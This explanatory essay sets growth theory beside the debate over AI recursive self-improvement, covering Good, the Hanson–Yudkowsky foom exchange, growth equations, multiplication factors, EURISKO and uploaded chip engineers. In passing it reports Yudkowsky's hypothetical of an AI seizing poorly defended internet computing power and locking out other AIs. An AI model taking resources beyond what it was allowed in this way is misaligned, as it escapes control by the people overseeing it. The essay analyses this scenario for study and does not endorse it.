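# Recursive Self-Improvement and Economic Growth Theory: When One Kind of Growth Makes Further Growth Easier

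## The dispute and the mathematics of growth it turns on

Recursive self-improvement occurs when a system improves itself and then uses the improvement to improve itself again. The term usually refers to artificial intelligence. An AI that is good at designing AI could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and some researchers expect such progress to become extremely fast. Economies are full of similar loops. Better tools help toolmakers make better tools, and a richer country can pay for more of the research that made it rich. Yet world output has grown at a roughly steady percentage rate for decades. If economies have always worked this way, does it matter that one kind of growth makes another easier?

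### Good's argument and the debate that followed

The best-known form of the argument about machines comes from I. J. Good, a statistician who worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind.

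Three years earlier, Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, had described a plainer route. Engineers would first build a machine with no more mental potential than a small lizard. They would then spend many times as much on one with the potential of a human baby, and slightly more on one with the potential of a baby Newton. They would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. Good used "explosive" to mean faster than anything that had ever happened in any science. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he bet against one, and guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

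The word "unquestionably" is too strong. Even if each machine can design a better one, it remains uncertain how much better the next will be and how long it will take to design. If every gain were half the size of the one before, the machines could keep improving forever, but their total gain would never exceed twice the first.

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they then shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) reprints the exchange ("foom" is slang for an AI's very rapid improvement of its own abilities). They agreed on much, including that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century. They disagreed about whether a single hand-coded AI might go suddenly and without warning from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. According to Kaj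 Sotala's summary in the book, Hanson put the chance below 1% and Yudkowsky above 10%.

Yudkowsky rested the case largely on recursion, by which he meant that a process's output improves the process itself. Hanson replied that many innovations widen the range of things people can change, and that each addition helps everything else to grow. "Why aren't all these changes 'recursive'?" he asked. His examples from growth theory include larger populations that make more inventions, cheaper transport that widens markets, and cheaper data storage. In December 2008 he also objected to the mathematics, arguing that anyone who picks two things that speed each other up, and leaves out everything else, can get equations that go to infinity.

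The two debated in person in June 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of the new world than the first movers in farming or industry had controlled of theirs. The audience began 45 to 40 in favour and ended 33 to 32 against. Hanson, who had opposed the motion, gave the result little weight because he thought contrarians usually win such votes. The vote also did not address how fast growth would be, since the motion was about who would end up in control.

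In 2013 both returned to the subject. Hanson argued that the concepts for thinking about a self-improving AI should come mainly from the economics of growth. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, partly adopted this approach and recast Good's thesis as a question about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more intelligence an AI gains when it uses its intelligence to improve itself. With low returns the process fizzles out, with middling returns it grows steadily as the world economy does, and with high returns it explodes. A single equation can make this question much more precise.

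### One equation and three kinds of growth

A growth rate is a change expressed as a percentage of the starting amount. An economy that goes from 100 to 102 in a year has grown by 2%, and so has one that goes from 1,000 to 1,020, although the second added ten times as much. A differential equation gives the speed at which a quantity is changing at each moment, often in terms of the quantity's current size. Given the equation and a starting value, one can work out the quantity's path from there on.

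Let A stand for whatever is improving, which might be an economy's technology or the ability of an AI. The expression dA/dt means the speed at which A is rising, or roughly the amount that a year adds to it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of AI that helps to build better AI, starts from a form that economists commonly use:

dA/dt = kA^r

The constant k sets the overall pace. The returns exponent r determines how much the current level of A affects the speed of further improvement. Doubling A multiplies that speed by about 1.4 if r is 1/2, by 2 if r is 1, and by 4 if r is 2. If r is 0, the level of A makes no difference and A grows linearly. If r is negative, improvement slows as A rises.

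Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, kA^(r−1). If r is below 1, this rate falls as A rises. If r is exactly 1, the rate is constant, so A grows exponentially. If r is above 1, the rate rises with A.

Take three cases that all start at A = 1 and grow at first by 2% a year, so that k is 0.02. With t in years, the solutions are:

- for r = 1/2, A = (1 + 0.01t)²
- for r = 1, A = e^(0.02t), where e is about 2.718
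- for r = 2, A = 1/(1 − 0.02t)

| Year | r = 1/2 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 25 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 40 | 1.96 | 2.23 | 5 |
| 49 | 2.22 | 2.66 | 50 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |

The three curves are nearly identical for the first ten years. By year 49, the first is growing at about 1.3% a year, the second still at 2%, and the third at 100%.

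The infinity in the last row comes from adding up the doubling times. On the first curve, A takes 41 years to double and another 59 to double again. On the exponential, every doubling takes about 35 years. On the third curve, the first doubling takes 25 years, the second 12.5 and the third 6.25. Each takes half as long as the one before, and the sum 25 + 12.5 + 6.25 + … is 50, so infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years. Growth is called hyperbolic when its percentage rate rises with the level and the equation reaches infinity at a finite date.

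In this equation, A reaches infinity at a finite date whenever r is above 1, but the date depends heavily on how far above. With the same start and the same k, A reaches infinity in year 50 if r is 2, in year 100 if r is 1.5, and in year 500 if r is 1.1. Values of r close to 1 would also be very hard to tell apart from fifty years of noisy data, because A would by then be 2.59 with r = 0.9, 2.72 with r = 1, and 2.87 with r = 1.1. After five hundred years, A would be about 1,000 with r = 0.9 and about 22,000 with r = 1, but would have no finite value with r = 1.1. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* makes the general point that behaviour near the borderline is extremely sensitive to small differences, whereas measurements of intelligence are rough.

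If k doubles while r stays at 1, growth rises from 2% to 4% a year and stays there. That could transform a society, but growth would still be exponential. In the December 2008 post, Hanson wrote that dozens of factors speed each other up and that together they usually produce exponential growth, "with rare jumps to faster growth rates". In the equation, that means r is about 1 and k has jumped a few times.

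Probably nobody who uses these equations expects a real quantity such as economic output to become infinite. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the usual view is that the equation will stop matching reality at some point before the date when it gives an infinite value. An animal population, for example, can grow exponentially for a while, until crowding that was at first too slight to notice makes it level off. Something similar would have to happen to the third curve before year 50. Physicists likewise often read an infinity in a model as a sign that the equation has stopped describing the world and that some process they left out must take over.

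The equation is still useful. A model that held until year 49 and then failed would have correctly predicted growth up to that point, including the third curve's tenfold rise between year 40 and year 49, which people living through it would most have wanted to know about.

### Technology, returns and ideas

Growth theory is the branch of economics that studies why economies produce more over decades and centuries, and why growth is faster in some periods and places than in others. Its models typically connect four quantities: output, which is everything the economy produces; labour, which is the work people do; capital, which is the stock of machines, buildings and equipment; and A, which economists call technology, productivity, knowledge or ideas.

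"Technology" is broader here than in ordinary speech. If a bakery starts to turn out 10% more loaves with the same staff, hours and equipment, its technology has risen by 10%, whether the cause was a new kind of yeast, a better recipe or a more sensible order of work. Economists cannot count ideas directly, so they usually infer A from the part of output that labour and capital do not account for.

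A common way to write the relation is

output = A × capital^(1/3) × labour^(2/3)

The fractional powers express diminishing returns, meaning each extra unit of an input adds less output than the one before. If the bakery buys more ovens and hires nobody, the second oven adds 26% of the original output, the third 18% and the fourth 15%, because the same two bakers must tend them all. With increasing returns, by contrast, doubling the inputs more than doubles the output.

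The same terms apply to the growth equation, but there the input is A and the output is the speed at which A improves. Returns are diminishing if r is below 1 and increasing if r is above 1. The two uses are easy to confuse. Ovens can have diminishing returns in making bread while knowledge has increasing returns in making more knowledge, so evidence about returns to ovens does not settle the question of returns to knowledge.

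The direct effect of knowledge on further knowledge does not determine r by itself, because A may also act through something else. Suppose that the speed of improvement is proportional to the square root of A multiplied by the number of researchers. If that number stays fixed, r is 1/2 and growth slows. If better technology allows the number of researchers to rise in proportion to A, r becomes 1/2 + 1 = 3/2, and A grows to infinity in a finite time. Each link through which one kind of growth makes another easier can add to r in this way. Whether r exceeds 1 depends on the strength of these links and of any effects that reduce r.

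Ideas, unlike the bakery's ovens, are also nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use one at once without using it up. A baker has to wait while another's loaves fill the oven, but both can use the same recipe at the same time. An owner who wants to double production can open a second bakery with a second oven and two more bakers, but doesn't need a second recipe. In the formula above, doubling capital and labour doubles output if A stays the same, and doubling A as well multiplies output by four. An economy can thus have increasing returns overall even though adding only ovens or only bakers brings diminishing returns. Finding an idea also costs the same however many people use it, so a trick that saves one loaf a day in one bakery can save ten thousand a day in ten thousand bakeries at no extra cost of discovery.

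Yudkowsky briefly raised the property in 2008, under the heading "Rivalness/Exclusivity", when he and Hanson were listing what might let one competitor pull far ahead of the rest. He noted that more than one party can in principle use a good design, unless patents prevent it, whereas an AI that seized poorly defended computing power on the internet might then keep other AIs off it. Economists would treat rivalry and excludability as separate properties. A patent lets its owner legally exclude others from a design, but the design remains nonrival, and once the patent lapses everyone can use it at the same time. Computing power is rival because a chip that is busy with one program has less time for another. An AI project needs both methods that anyone who learns them can copy and chips that somebody has to make one by one.

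## What Yudkowsky meant by recursion

The growth equation gives the speed at which A improves but doesn't specify what improves it. In an economy, people do most of the improving. They breed the yeast, try out the recipes and reorganise the bakery, and they may or may not get better at this work over time. Yudkowsky's argument about recursion starts from the difference between the things that improve and whatever improves them. He set it out in June 2008, five months before the main exchange with Hanson, in the blog post *Optimization and the Singularity*, which he called a "down payment" on a fuller account.

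### Searching for designs

Yudkowsky used "optimization process" to mean anything that can hit small targets in a large "search space", which may consist of possible designs or possible futures. The smaller the targets it can hit, the more powerful it is. If someone rearranged a car's atoms at random, the result would almost certainly not be a working vehicle of any kind, because working vehicles are a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements. So where there are cars, an optimization process must be picking out arrangements far better than chance would.

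Natural selection counts as an optimization process, although nobody steers it. Organisms that copy themselves better leave more copies, and over many generations this produces wings and eyes. Human thought is also one, and it is much faster. Yudkowsky wrote that natural selection needs hundreds of generations to do anything and millions of years to produce a complex new design, whereas a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

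Other animals' brains have done little by this standard. A beaver builds dams but cannot work out how to build a hive, and whatever a cat learns is lost when it dies. Humans can design almost anything, and language and writing let their designs accumulate. Yudkowsky thought much of his disagreement with Hanson came from this way of looking at history, because Hanson looked at populations and their use of resources.

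### The protected level

Yudkowsky next separated the object level, the things a process improves, from the meta level, the process that improves them. Before humans, the object level included butterflies and cats, and the meta level included mutation, sexual recombination and selection. A cat is far more complicated than natural selection, which is a short list of steps that, as Yudkowsky put it, "just started happening one day".

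The products of evolution often make further evolution easier. Once an animal has a patch of light-sensitive skin, for example, a mutation that forms a crude lens over it becomes useful. But the lens does not change how mutation and selection work. Yudkowsky used the term "protected level" for a part of an improving process that the process's own products never change. He compared it to an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, which cannot rewrite it.

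Yudkowsky argued that the human brain is the protected level in the history of science and technology. Discoveries lead to more discoveries, but the people who make them have the same brain structures as the first farmers. Science teaches people to think better, but he thought its effect on the brain was shallow. For example, the first person to state Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence, did not automatically start to think by it.

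Progress can speed up while the thing producing it stays the same. Suppose an inventor tests ten designs a day and one design in a thousand works, so a success comes every hundred days. If each success leads to a region of the search space where good designs are more common, the odds might improve to one in a hundred. Successes would then come every ten days, though the inventor would still test ten designs a day. Yudkowsky pictured this as a search that leaps from island to island, where good islands tend to lie near better ones, "but the jumper doesn't change its legs". He thought that nearly all past acceleration was of this kind.

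Yudkowsky allowed a few exceptions: cells, DNA and sexual reproduction in evolution, and science and writing in human history. Sexual reproduction is the clearest case. It lets useful mutations from two family lines combine in one descendant, which changes how natural selection searches for every later trait. In his account, each exception began a new epoch in which everything went faster, until the process became fixed again in its new form.

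An AI able to redesign itself could improve the system it thinks with. In a December 2008 post, reprinted by Hanson and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI asked to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. This is like any other programming problem, except that the AI's own memory runs on the old algorithm. If the AI succeeds, it can install the new algorithm and tackle the next problem with a better memory. This differs from an engineer building a bridge. Natural selection built the engineer's brain, the brain's circuits do the thinking, scientific method guides the study of gravity, and knowledge of gravity guides the design, but the finished bridge does not change the engineer's brain.

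Some things would stay fixed even for the AI, including the laws of physics and, at first, the machine code it runs on. Yudkowsky did not think these mattered, because they do not do the optimizing. Feedback counts as recursion in his sense only if it repeatedly improves whatever does the optimizing, and by enough to matter.

Such feedback need not be fast. An AI too weak to improve itself would achieve nothing, just as a chimpanzee would if told to rewrite its own brain. But if the AI were strong enough, Yudkowsky argued, graphs of past progress against time would be a poor guide, because a nearly constant process had produced the progress in all of them. He preferred to ask how much product a given amount of optimization yields. That relation could stay the same while progress over time looked completely different.

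He later illustrated the point with a bond that pays $10 of interest a year. An owner who spends the interest has received $20 after two years and $30 after three. An owner who uses it to buy more bonds gets exponential growth from the same rate of return. The example shows how feeding output back into input changes a growth curve, but it is an imperfect model of the AI because reinvesting never improves the interest rate. An AI that rewrote its own algorithms would be changing something more like the rate.

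Yudkowsky also considered a smaller change to the protected level. He could "well believe" that if drugs became available that each added five IQ points, the economy would start doubling in something like seven years. He expected the general pattern of growth to survive even this large change, because human brains would still be doing the work in much the same way. He objected to forecasting a single doubling time for the next big innovation without first asking whether it would be a drug of this sort or a self-improving AI.

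### Objections to the idea of a fixed brain

Readers of the post doubted that the brain is protected at all. One commenter pointed out that some blind people learn to echolocate, that their visual cortex can process braille, and that taxi drivers' hippocampi grow. Yudkowsky later answered that he meant brains have constant rules for adapting, and that the connections could change freely under those rules. The commenter replied that nobody knew whether the brain has such fixed rules.

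Yudkowsky's answer seems right as far as it goes, since learning braille does not give anyone a better method of learning. But it makes the idea harder to apply, because whether a level is protected depends on which part of a system one thinks is doing the improving, and for the brain that is partly a guess.

Another commenter argued that brains had been shaping brains for millions of years, because animals choose their mates. Yudkowsky thought this missed the point. An ancestor who preferred clever partners may have strengthened selection for cleverness, but did not look at a mutation in a partner's visual cortex and foresee what it might make possible. Mating choices changed what natural selection favoured, but selection still worked blindly, one step at a time.

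The objection most relevant to speed is that each further gain in intelligence might take exponentially more work than the one before. If so, even an AI with no protected level would slow down. Yudkowsky replied that natural selection had put roughly constant pressure on the human lineage without running into this exponential difficulty. In Hanson and Yudkowsky, he adds that the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*, and that the human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size.

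This evidence is relevant but limited. It comes from a single line of descent, the one that happened to produce beings who study the question. Yudkowsky himself allowed that selection on the brain may have intensified over the last few million years, in which case returns could have been diminishing even though progress was steady. The record also stops at the human level, and the dispute is about what happens above it.

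### Slope, resources and efficiency

In November 2008, Yudkowsky broke the speed of an optimization process into three quantities. Slope is how good and how plentiful the improvements are near the current design. Resources are what the process can use to search for them, such as a program's computing power or the size of a population. Efficiency is how much searching the process does with its resources, and it depends on how the process is built.

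The inventor whose odds went from one in a thousand to one in a hundred had a steeper slope. Having ten inventors instead of one would have increased resources, and a better way of choosing which designs to test would have raised efficiency. The table applies the same scheme to larger innovations, mostly following Yudkowsky's comments on them.

| Innovation | Main change | How it works |
|---|---|---|
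| Cells | Slope | Chemicals inside a boundary can specialise, and the benefits stay inside |
| DNA | Slope, and arguably efficiency | Storing information becomes a separate job from doing chemistry, and copies are more accurate |
| Sexual reproduction | Efficiency | Selection can try new combinations of existing genes |
| Bodies of many specialised cells | Slope | New body plans become possible |
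| Better use of food | Resources | The same land supports more individuals |
| Science | Efficiency | The same brains find things out by better methods |
| An AI's redesign of itself | Efficiency | The algorithms that do the searching improve |

An object-level innovation can thus affect the meta level by adding resources, but the effect may be small. Yudkowsky guessed, without doing the math, that the speed of evolution rises with the logarithm of population size until the population is already producing every nearby mutation. If so, growing from 10,000 individuals to 100,000 would add no more speed than growing from 1,000 to 10,000.

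Yudkowsky's own examples are hard to classify under this scheme. In June, he had listed cells and DNA among the rare changes to the process. By November he thought that cells had mostly changed the slope, and that whether they also changed the process was "a matter of taste". He suggested that anything that restructures the search as drastically as DNA did should perhaps count as a change to the process too, and then remarked that his abstractions were already breaking down. If a big enough change in slope counts as a change in the process, the difference between ordinary invention and recursion is one of degree.

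Yudkowsky did not claim that changes to the process always matter more than other changes. He wrote that most of the history of life consists of one innovation opening the way to others, because changes to the process are so rare. Hardly any occurred between the first sexually reproducing animals and the first humans, although brains improved a great deal. Even exponential acceleration could come from slope alone, if more knowledge brings more chances to improve that knowledge. His thesis was that all this had happened without recursion, and that we should expect much more with it.

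Such changes are rare, he argued, because natural selection cannot favour a trait for speeding up evolution a thousand generations later. The trait must help its carriers within a generation or two or it will disappear, which is partly why biologists still find the origin of sex puzzling. An engineer who wants a better search method can set out to build one, so the small number of such changes in the fossil record is weak evidence of how hard they would be for an AI to find.

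Hanson agreed that innovations at the meta level may well be larger on average, but said that other properties, such as how much new search space an innovation opens, also help to predict its effect. He was more troubled by the lack of evidence. If Yudkowsky could not connect these abstractions to the historical record, Hanson wrote, he had better have some other data to connect them to. Yudkowsky conceded that nobody could easily see the effect of sexual reproduction in the fossil record, even though it should have made evolution faster. Without separate measurements of slope, resources and efficiency, it is too easy to credit a burst of progress to whichever of them suits the argument.

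The philosopher Nick Bostrom later used a simpler scheme in his book *Superintelligence*, which *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* reviews. In this scheme, the rate at which a system's intelligence rises equals the optimization power applied to it divided by its "recalcitrance", or how strongly it resists improvement. Yudkowsky's resources and efficiency correspond roughly to Bostrom's optimization power, and a steep slope to low recalcitrance.

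### Cascades, cycles, insight and magic

Recursion was one of the reasons Yudkowsky gave for expecting an AI to advance in jumps. He described three others in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, also from November 2008, and a fourth the next day.

A cascade is a series of different developments, each leading to the next. Farming kept people in one place, which led to regular trade, then to records of debt, and then to writing. Farming also produced surpluses and cities, where some people could spend their whole lives on one subject. Yudkowsky suspected that something similar had happened to our ancestors' brains, with each new ability making the next more useful, and that it never got started in chimpanzees. Seen from far enough away, a cascade can look like a sudden leap even if the process behind it works at a constant rate.

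In a cycle, the same step repeats, and each output becomes the next input. Yudkowsky's example was a nuclear chain reaction, which grows or dies out depending on how many more atoms each splitting atom causes to split. Uranium atoms never get better at splitting, so a cycle can grow explosively without changing the process that drives it. Yudkowsky thought economists were good at studying cycles because they repeat. If someone turns a potato and an hour's work into a potato clock and sells it for two potatoes, they can do the same tomorrow, and an economist can observe it each time. Discoveries are harder to study this way because each is different and happens only once.

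An insight is a piece of knowledge that makes many problems easier to solve, as calculus did in physics. Evolution's closest equivalent is the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, which can now make far more kinds of protein than it did when it first appeared. Insights often lead to other insights, but they don't cycle, so repeating Newton's work would not produce a second calculus twice as powerful.

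Yudkowsky used "magic" to mean advances that people could not have imagined beforehand. Victorians asked about the future would have talked of flying machines and gigantic engines, but hardly any would have thought of nanotechnology. He argued that if a mind smarter than ours looked for ways to improve itself, we should expect some of its methods to surprise us. This is a fair reason to be unsure about the upper limits of self-improvement, but a weaker reason to expect it to be fast, because unforeseen obstacles could also slow it down.

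None of the four requires a process to change itself. They can still bring about such a change, as when farming led to writing and writing changed how people think. They also make recursion hard to recognise from outside, since a sudden advance by an AI might result from one good insight by its programmers. Establishing recursion would require showing that the AI's earlier improvements had made it better at finding the later ones.

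### EURISKO

When Yudkowsky wrote, the best available test was a program from the early 1980s. Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher at Stanford, built EURISKO out of heuristics, or rules of thumb. Some suggested things to try, and others suggested new heuristics. The second kind could operate on any heuristic, including itself. For example, EURISKO began with the rule "investigate extreme cases" and moved on to "investigate cases close to extremes". Lenat said most of the conceptual effort went into finding a way to write the rules so that they could modify one another and usually still work.

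EURISKO became famous through *Traveller*, a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships under fixed rules and a budget. The journalist George Johnson described how the program worked in the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*. EURISKO stored each concept, such as an energy gun, as a box with slots that pointed to other boxes. It designed ships, simulated a battle, analysed the result, adjusted the fleets and fought again, about 10,000 times. Lenat entered the resulting fleet in the 1981 tournament and won.

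Yudkowsky called EURISKO, in an important sense, more recursive than either humans or natural selection, because it could change the rules by which it made changes. Yet its improvements did not lead to enough further improvements, and eventually Lenat could not push it any further. Yudkowsky attributed this to a lack of insight. EURISKO changed itself either blindly or by some simple rule, so it searched slowly and soon used up the few opportunities within reach. He drew a similar lesson from compilers, programs that translate code and can make it run faster. A compiler that speeds itself up still applies the same optimizations as before, so it gains very little from a second round.

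EURISKO therefore shows that access to one's own rules is not enough for full recursion, which also requires the changes to keep coming and to matter. What else it shows is less certain because, according to later accounts, Lenat reviewed its work, corrected flawed rules and removed unpromising ones. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation, he credited 60% of the win to himself and 40% to EURISKO. So Lenat was doing part of the optimizing, and the loop was less closed than Yudkowsky's description suggests. It is also unclear how much of EURISKO's 40% came from rules it had invented, and how much from fighting thousands of battles that nobody would have had the patience to fight by hand.

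A contributor to the discussion of *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win* went further and thought it likely that Lenat had won the tournament, using EURISKO as the tool for the simulations. The surviving evidence does not settle this. Even the descriptions of the fleet disagree. Johnson wrote of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, but Lenat in 2009 remembered a huge number of small craft with powerful weapons and no defences. A list of the 1981 fleet posted by collins355, in *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*, has 96 ships, of which 75 are armoured missile ships. The list fits Johnson's earlier account, which is a reason not to rely heavily on later memories of the program.

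Researchers did surprisingly little to follow up on EURISKO. *Let's reimplement EURISKO*, a forum post, found almost no later work beyond some improvements claimed by the computer scientist Ken Haase, which Yudkowsky disputed. For decades, outsiders also had no source code to examine. In November 2023, three months after Lenat's death, White_Flame reported in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that he or she had found it in a public archive of old Stanford files, mostly by trying file names from Lenat's thesis. Researchers can now, in principle, run EURISKO without Lenat's help and count how many of its new rules led to further useful ones. That count would be much more direct evidence about recursion than a tournament win.

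### How the term widened

Yudkowsky was writing about self-improving machines well before the debate with Hanson. He called the starting point "seed AI", a program that could understand and improve its own design. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) asked how to build such a mind that would act benevolently. In 2008 he wanted to keep the meaning of "recursive self-improvement" narrow. People kept telling him that humanity was already improving itself, and he answered that inventing agriculture and using it to support more inventors is different from rewriting one's own source code. The two might behave alike, but that had to be argued, and using one term for both would hide the question.

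The philosopher Toby Ord credits the term to Yudkowsky's work of 2001 but uses it much more broadly. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026), he applies it to an AI that builds an entirely new system as well as one that edits its own files. He also includes cases where humans still do almost all the work, and cases where the gains soon fade or only speed up progress by a fixed multiple.

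The first of these extensions makes little difference to Yudkowsky's argument. If an AI designs its successor, and the successor is better at designing the one after that, no protected level is left, even if the two systems count as different AIs. Counting cases where humans do most of the work changes the argument more. In 2008, Yudkowsky described a stage in which programmers would push an immature AI along with their own knowledge and ingenuity, and he said they would get no benefit from recursion during it. Under Ord's definition, recursive self-improvement can be under way at that stage if the AI is helping at all.

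## How strong a feedback loop must be, and three definitions of "recursive"

EURISKO changed its own rules for a while and then ran out of useful changes. Whether such a feedback loop dies out depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next. Yudkowsky borrowed a measure of this from nuclear physics.

When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. Physicists use k, the multiplication factor, for the average number of further splits that one split causes. For a system that improves itself, k is the average number of further improvements that one improvement causes. If improvements differ in size, k is instead the size of the improvements that follow relative to those that came before. This k is different from the constant k in the growth equation.

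### A compiler and a reactor

Yudkowsky's example of a weak loop, which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, is a compiler that optimizes its own code. He imagined one that always runs out of time before it has searched all the possible optimizations, so that a second run could find something new. Suppose the first run makes the compiler 20% faster. The second run then gets through 20% more of the search in the same time and finds speedups worth 24% instead of 20%. The third run gives 24.8% (20% × 1.24), and the fourth gives 24.96%.

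If s is the compiler's speed relative to the original version, each run produces a new speed of 1 + 0.2s. The gains stop when a run gives back the speed it started with:

s = 1 + 0.2s, so s = 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25

The compiler therefore never gets more than 25% faster. The original speed and the successive gains, 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008 + …, add up to 1.25. Here k is 0.2, and for any k below 1 the total is 1/(1 − k). A k of 0.5 would double the compiler's speed, and a k of 0.99 would multiply it by a hundred, so gains that shrink each round can still add up to a large speedup. Yudkowsky admitted that the arithmetic is unrealistic, because it assumes that 20% more searching finds 20% more speedups. If the best optimizations tend to turn up early, a real compiler would gain less than 25%.

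Enrico Fermi's team at the University of Chicago built a loop past the threshold in December 1942. They stacked uranium and graphite in layers, which raised k, and used rods that absorb neutrons to hold it down. At first, each time Fermi had the last rod pulled out a little further, the neutron count rose and then levelled off, much as the compiler's speed does. Then he had it pulled out another twelve inches, and the count kept rising. The US government's official account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, puts k at about 1.0006 with all the absorbers removed.

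At a k of 0.9994, one split leads on average to about 1,700 splits in all, and then the chain dies out. At 1.0006, the reaction grows for as long as k stays there. According to *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Fermi had calculated that the pile would cross the threshold between its 56th and 57th layers, so its behavior at 56 layers was a poor guide to its behavior at 57.

The speed of growth depends on both the multiplication factor and the generation time, which is the time one full trip round the loop takes. With k at 1.0006, the reaction needs about 1,155 generations to double. The output of Fermi's reactor doubled every two minutes, so its average generation lasted about a tenth of a second. If a generation lasted a month, doubling at the same k would take 96 years. The reactor's output was only about half a watt, according to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's scientific information office.

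If k is above 1 and both k and the generation time stay constant, each generation is larger than the last by the same percentage. Growth is then exponential, which corresponds to r = 1 in the growth equation. Growth accelerates only if k rises or the generations get shorter.

Even for uranium, k was hard to predict. The Smyth Report says that the designers had allowed a generous margin, and that the pile worked when only partly built, which showed that their estimates of k had been too low. Predicting k for an AI would be harder still, because each improvement would be a different discovery, and one could at best estimate an average k over many of them. That average could also change. A commenter on one of his later posts compared a chain reaction to a forest fire in dry tinder, because an atom can split only once. An AI might likewise have a k well above 1 until it used up the easy improvements.

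### Earnings that feed back into earnings

The compiler gains 20% on its first run but stops at a total of 25%, because it works on the same program every time and finds mostly the same speedups. Savings that grow by only 4% a year can keep growing forever, since each year's interest is earned on a balance that already includes last year's interest.

Yudkowsky returned to savings in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a blog post of December 2008, after his discussion with Hanson had stalled over the word "recursion". He imagined a friend who earns $100,000 a year and spends all of it. The friend then buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and spends the $500 too. Total earnings after t years are $100,500t with the bond, compared with $100,000t without it. The friend has used earnings to raise earnings, but only once, so total earnings still grow in a straight line.

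The friend then offers to buy a $100 bond every year. At 5% interest, this raises annual income by another $5 each year, and total earnings start to curve very slightly upwards. But there is still no feedback, because the friend would buy the same $100 bond regardless of earnings. If the friend received an unexpected $10,000, none of it would go into bonds. Investing 0.1% of all earnings would create feedback, though it would be extremely weak. At 5% interest, earnings would compound at 0.005% a year, doubling in about 14,000 years.

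In the last version, the friend starts with $100,000 in bonds at 5% and reinvests 80% of the interest. The holding grows by 0.8 × 5%, or 4%, a year. After 50 years it is worth about $711,000. If the friend had spent all the interest, it would still be worth $100,000.

So the step has to repeat, and the amount that goes back in has to rise with the amount that comes out, by enough to matter over the period one cares about.

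### Engineers who run on their own chips

A commenter, Tim Tyler, had been arguing that human technology was already improving itself. Yudkowsky summarized this view as the claim that chip engineers use computers, so Moore's law is already recursive. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every couple of years, but Yudkowsky used the name loosely for the whole family of computing trends, with a doubling time of 18 months. He answered Tyler by comparing the real chip industry with an imaginary one.

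In the imaginary industry, the engineers are uploads, human minds that run as software, and they run on the chips they design. Their customers and investors run on these chips too, and robots speed up to match. Yudkowsky said this was not "the tiniest bit realistic". He also thought it missed the most interesting part of the subject because it makes minds faster but not smarter, and a chimpanzee could not do in a hundred years what a human does in ninety-five.

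Suppose chip speed doubles after every 18 months of work, as the engineers experience time. The first doubling takes 18 calendar months. The engineers then move onto the new chips and think twice as fast, so their next 18 months of work take 9 calendar months, and the 18 months after that take 4.5. The sum 18 + 9 + 4.5 + … is 36, so chip speed becomes infinite after three years.

If the engineers can upgrade continuously, they don't have to wait for a full doubling before they benefit. Let y be the number of months they have experienced, and t the number of calendar months. After y months of their work, chip speed is 2^(y/18), which is the same as e^(ay) with a = ln 2/18, or about 0.0385. Chip speed is also the rate at which their own time passes, so

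dy/dt = e^(ay)

Starting from y = 0, the solution is y = −(1/a) ln(1 − at). y reaches infinity at t = 1/a, or after about 26 months.

| Chip speed | Months of work by the engineers | Calendar months, upgrading at each doubling | Calendar months, upgrading continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 18 | 18 | 13.0 |
| 4 | 36 | 27 | 19.5 |
| 8 | 54 | 31.5 | 22.7 |
| 16 | 72 | 33.8 | 24.3 |
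| 1,024 | 180 | 35.96 | 25.94 |
| infinite | infinite | 36 | 26.0 |

In the growth equation, this is the case r = 2. If A is chip speed, then with human engineers dA/dt = aA, which is exponential growth. Uploaded engineers fit A times as much work into each calendar month, so dA/dt = aA².

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff had published a similar series in 1985, with doublings that took two years, one year, half a year and so on, adding up to four years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, which retells it, shows that when progress comes in steps, it becomes infinite in a finite time only if the time per step shrinks towards zero. Suppose that making a new generation of chips always takes at least one calendar month, however fast the engineers think. The doublings would then take 18, 9, 4.5, 2.25 and 1.125 months, and one month each after that. Growth would become exponential,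 multiplying chip speed by about 4,000 every year.

A temporary obstacle causes less delay if engineers are already thinking faster when they reach it. Yudkowsky considered a world where human engineers get stuck in 2020 and need ten years to find the next breakthrough. Uploaded engineers would also need ten years of their own time. But if they had moved onto their chips at the end of 2008, they would reach the obstacle after eight doublings, thinking 256 times as fast as people do, and progress would stop for about two weeks. If the same obstacle came before the first doubling, it would delay them the full ten years.

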